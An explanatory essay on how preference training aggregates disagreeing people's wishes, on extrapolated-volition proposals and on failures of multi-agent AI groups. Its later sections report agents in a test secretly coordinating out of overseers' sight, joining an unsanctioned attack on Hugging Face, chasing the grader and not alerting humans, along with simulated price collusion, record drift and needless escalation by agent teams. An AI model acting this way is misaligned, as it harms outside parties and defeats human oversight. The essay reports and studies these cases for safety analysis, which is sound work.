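### How preference training combines people's wishes

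Developers often shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual formula for fitting the scores is

probability that a person prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

where r(y) is the score of answer y. This treats every comparison as a noisy reading of one scale that everybody shares. When people really disagree, the scores have to combine their views, whether or not anyone planned it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that they do so by Borda count.

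Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and can give every answer any score. The best-fitting scores then satisfy, for each answer y,

average over z of the share preferring y to z = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is y's Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn answers. The right side is a strictly increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every answer. So an answer with a higher Borda score also gets a higher reward.

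Suppose 100 villagers rank three options for the tannery. Fifty-five put closing it first, fitting filters second and leaving it alone last. The other 45 put fitting filters first, leaving it alone second and closing it last.

| Answer | Preferred to "close it" | Preferred to "fit filters" | Preferred to "leave it alone" | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close it | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
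| Fit filters | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| Leave it alone | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

Closing the tannery would win a majority vote against either alternative, but fitting filters gets the highest score. The scores imply that 63% of villagers prefer filters to closure, but only 45% do.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the training is for. Borda scores favour answers that few people strongly dislike, and every villager ranks filters first or second. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that such a rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that no way of training on preferences is neutral, because each contains a rule for making collective decisions. Seemingly minor data processing can change that rule. Developers often record only which of two answers the majority preferred and discard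 the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, which would put closure first.

The result also depends on which answers people get to compare. Suppose the list contains nine wordings of "fit filters", and the villagers split evenly between any two of them. Closure now overtakes filters, even though no villager has changed their mind. Each wording of "fit filters" is compared mostly with the other wordings, and it wins only half of those comparisons. Giving up Arrow's independence condition allows this to happen. The problem matters more here than in elections, because a language model writes the candidate answers and may produce many versions of one idea.

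Further training can magnify small differences in score. In the standard method, the model's new probability of giving answer y is proportional to

old probability of y × e^(β × r(y))

where β sets how hard the training pushes. At β = 5, the gap of 0.53 makes the model's odds of recommending filters rather than closure 14 times what they were.

Real scoring models are trained on only a few comparisons per question and have to estimate the rest, so their results may differ from an exact Borda count. But numerical scores can't form a cycle, so the trained model produces a coherent ranking even when the public's majority preferences are cyclic. The coherence comes from the method, and a different method could have produced a different ranking from the same people.

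### Choosing the rule openly

Since training has to combine people's preferences, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the method deliberately. They want developers to draw on social choice theory when deciding who gives feedback, what kind to collect, and how to combine and use it. The same questions arise when a developer trains a model on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Somebody has to turn many people's views into one list, and Halpern and colleagues add that somebody must also decide what happens when two principles conflict.

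Making the choice openly doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, but it lets people see which of his conditions the developer gave up and object if they would have kept it. Some newer methods don't use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, looks for a way of answering that is preferred at least half the time in direct comparisons with any alternative. For Condorcet's three factions, that means giving each of the three answers a third of the time. This treats the factions equally, but a thousand copies trained this way would give conflicting advice that no ranking could explain.

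### Betting that people would agree

All these methods take people's present wishes as they are. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. It would act only where these improved wishes agreed, and it would be easier for them to block an action than to start one.

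The proposal depends on human wishes converging on enough to guide the AI. Some disagreements would surely disappear, such as the one over whether the tannery's smoke makes people ill. But Ana and Ben might learn every relevant fact and still differ on how much health matters compared with jobs. The AI gets no guidance where people's improved wishes conflict, just as a group that ranks one option above another only when everyone does has no ranking when its members disagree. Requiring only a large majority would give the AI more guidance, but large majorities can form cycles too.

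Growing up together is also a form of coupling. In Macy and colleagues' parallel worlds, similar groups of Americans ended up with different party positions because different people happened to answer first. A simulation of people learning from one another could be just as sensitive to accidents. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem and wanted the AI to discount wishes that it could not predict reliably or that contradicted themselves. The AI could also run the simulation many times and keep only the results that recur. But a result can recur without anyone having a good reason for it. In Flint and colleagues' word game, large groups of agents reached the same result every time because of a slight bias in how they reacted to earlier rounds.

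People would have trouble checking the AI's work because it would be acting on wishes they don't yet have. The choice of whom to include also matters. If the AI starts from people now alive, future people and animals count only as far as the living would want them to.

Relying on people's values to agree looks safest when they need to agree on only a few things. People who disagree about nearly everything might still agree that an AI shouldn't start an epidemic, and acting on that agreement doesn't require a theory of how their other wishes would develop.

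### Do aligned members make an aligned group?

A model with well-chosen values may still behave differently when it works with other models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns organisations that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. Among other dangers, agents may pass errors along, reinforce one another's mistakes, or all fail on the same input because they share an underlying model. The report explains how to look for these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

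In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such failures in 15 simulated workplaces. The University of Notre Dame led the study, though people often attribute it to Microsoft Research, where one author works. In one test, ten agents discussed a false news story, and another agent summarized the discussion. Seven of the ten searched popular sources and three checked specialist ones. After five rounds, the summary wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs.

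In a medical test, five agents handled each case in turn. One proposed the treatment that the guidelines recommended, and the next, playing a biased senior doctor, proposed a worse one. The final plan was right in all ten runs when the later agents' instructions didn't mention the doctor's seniority. It was wrong in all ten when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though they also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

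These results show that a group can discard a correct answer that one of its members has given. They are weaker evidence about aligned members, because the researchers had told the senior doctor to be biased. In another test, three sellers sometimes kept prices high without being told to cooperate, but each had been told to maximise its own profit. There were also few runs. The sellers kept prices high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none with advice to think long term, and in three when they also had patient, reward-seeking personalities.

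The essay *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a closer test. Five agents handled operations, finance, customer service, engineering and compliance for an imaginary company after an outage at an important customer. The finance agent's note mentioned the timing of a release but left out the decision that had delayed it. The engineering agent worked from that note, the operations agent worked from the engineering agent's, and by the sixth round the cause was missing from the company's records. The billing system showed that the clock for compensating the customer had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger compensation. All five agents had received the decisive evidence in round five, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not drift.

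That contrast suggests that dividing the work caused the failure. However, the essay also lists several earlier scenarios in which the team stayed accurate, so the failure isn't typical of everything its author tried. A single agent also has all the information at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having several agents from the effect of splitting up the information. In some of the earlier scenarios, all the agents could read a shared memo, which the author dropped because it made the task too easy. A company that wanted to prevent drift might do well to include one.

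*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) compared single agents with teams on a larger scale, using 2,400 cases based on accident reports and similar records. A model had to decide whether to carry out a request, refuse it or refer it to someone more senior. In the team version, one agent looked for broken rules, one for hidden harm and one for a need for oversight, and a fourth made the decision. Across eight models, average accuracy fell from 59.1% for a single agent to 55.5% for the team, and needless referrals rose from 3.8% to 28.3%.

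Teamwork accounted for only part of the increase. When one agent considered all three concerns and passed its advice to the decision-maker, needless referrals averaged about 16%, and accuracy was 59.9%. Each specialist was also looking for a reason not to go ahead, so a team with different roles might have been too willing to go ahead. The way an organisation divides its work can therefore be enough to make it far more cautious than its members would be alone.

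### What the Hugging Face attack shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks found a way to leave one another messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and that about 700 of them joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

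The agents behaved like a group with a common purpose. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and developed rules for pausing one another's plans. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with more time left, so that the project could continue without it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One agent asked the board whether it could use email credentials from a system the agents had broken into to politely ask the owner of a non-public dataset for access. Another vetoed the idea because it would probably be unwanted contact or manipulation, and the first agent obeyed.

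But agents can share a purpose without sharing values. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they all wanted to pass a test whose automatic marking they didn't understand. METR had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the marking system and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. The agents that sacrificed their chances of passing often believed they had already ruined those chances, and other agents sometimes pressed them to go ahead.

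It is also not a clear case of aligned members forming a misaligned group. Agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that a single internal model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents may therefore have agreed as much because of their common training as because of anything they said on the board.

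The message board clearly made the agents more capable, and it may also have weakened their restraint. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that a way into Hugging Face's systems worked. The increase could be a cascade or a sensible response to news that the plan was feasible. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Only a few considered alerting a human, and none did. Separating the group's influence from the agents' own tendencies would require running the same agents on the same tasks without a message board, which the investigators couldn't do because they had no access to the main model.

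### Do more capable models solve the problem?

There is a good case for optimism. In the Music Lab study with AI agents, more capable models copied less. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* similarly found that, across 23 models, those that scored higher on a general knowledge test gave up fewer correct answers when a unanimous group was wrong (a correlation of −0.64), while size made no difference. The correlation was stronger across the test's 57 subjects, at −0.92. Models therefore yield mostly where they know least, which is often sensible.

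Working together also improves many answers. Discussion made El and colleagues' communities better at mathematics, and Han and colleagues' GPT-4o agents judged more claims correctly when they all heard one another. In DiscernBench, the team arrangement raised accuracy by 9 and 12 points for the two models that did worst alone, but lowered accuracy for the other six.

This evidence mostly concerns questions with correct answers, and conformity seems to depend heavily on how well a model can check the answer. When models had to recall a fact without being given options, a group giving a wrong answer overturned 78% of correct answers that were numbers and 60% of those that were people's names. The paper explains this by suggesting that models conform most when they have no way to check an answer themselves. Whether health matters more than jobs is at least as hard to check as a number, so a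 model that resists its peers on mathematics may still follow them on values. And if a group is pursuing a bad aim, greater ability makes it more dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest precaution is to have each agent record its judgment before it reads anyone else's. This keeps early answers from setting off a cascade and gives the designer a baseline for later answers. It can't remove errors that agents share because of their training. It also works badly when each agent holds only part of the evidence and the agents stop after recording their judgments, as with the councillors who all arrived preferring Dr Hill. The designer must still decide how to combine the answers. The DiscernBench specialists judged separately before seeing one another's views, and their teams still did worse on average.

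Mixing models from different developers makes identical errors less likely, but weaker models may lower the group's accuracy. Mixed groups can also divide by model family. Soffer and colleagues found that models gave in to a wrong majority about half as often when the majority was labelled as another model family as when nobody was labelled. A meaningless label such as "Group Green" reduced conformity even further, to less than a third of the unlabelled rate, so the models were reacting to the label rather than checking the answers more carefully. Agents that discount outsiders would probably also ignore them when they were right. Hiding the labels might help, but agents would then lose a clue about which peers to trust.

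Giving each agent fewer contacts slows the spread of mistakes and lets different views survive, but it slows the spread of corrections too. A sparse network may also settle into several local conventions, which is a poor result for a collective that has to act as one. Han and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off in their fact-checking agents.

Protecting dissent has clearer support. In *Conformity Mitigations*, when one member of an otherwise wrong group was correct, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 7.5 percentage points on the general knowledge test and by 16 on factual recall. What the dissenter said mattered more than the disagreement itself. Huang and colleagues suggest requiring a minority report, so that the evidence against a decision reaches whoever makes it. But a dissenter can have too much influence. In DiscernBench, the final agent sometimes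 followed a lone specialist against the other two, which led some models to escalate cases unnecessarily.

A mediator can help when members have different values. Huang and colleagues had three agents with conflicting cultural norms plan a festival. When the agent summarizing the discussion only listed disagreements, one of three runs occasionally reached the study's threshold for agreement. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs passed the threshold and stayed above it. But the same agent scored how close the group was to agreement, so it was partly judging its own proposals. A mediator that chooses which compromises to offer also gains some of an agenda setter's power.

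Designers can look for hidden tipping points by testing groups of several sizes with different initial splits of opinion, since tests of single agents or evenly split groups can miss them. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, beginning with simulations and only gradually exposing a system to situations where it could do harm. This takes time and money, and somebody has to read the results. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to study roughly a week of the agents' activity, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

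Making each agent harder to sway can also make it less likely to accept correct answers from its peers. *Conformity Mitigations* measured resistance, how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, how often it adopts a right answer from its peers when its own is wrong. The results for five ways of instructing models to answer under pressure, and for no special instruction, fell close to a single line, with higher resistance accompanied by lower receptivity. The strongest published method, Reflection, raised resistance on the general knowledge test by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3.

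Whether that is worthwhile depends on how good the peers are. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs. If its peers, when unanimous, are right with probability b, Reflection helps only if

0.8 × (1 − b) × 7.9 > 0.2 × b × 15.3

which means that b must be below about 67%. With better peers, the agent loses more by ignoring good corrections than it gains by rejecting bad ones.

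Reasoning step by step before answering was a partial exception. On subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On harder science questions and factual recall, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Reasoning helped where it gave the model evidence that didn't come from its peers.

Nobody can calculate b for questions of value, because there are no agreed right answers. A developer who makes agents stubborn will protect their trained values from a committed bloc, but will also make the agents less responsive to good arguments. If those values came from a Borda count that happened to include nine wordings of one answer, the agents would also defend whatever effect the duplicates had on the result.
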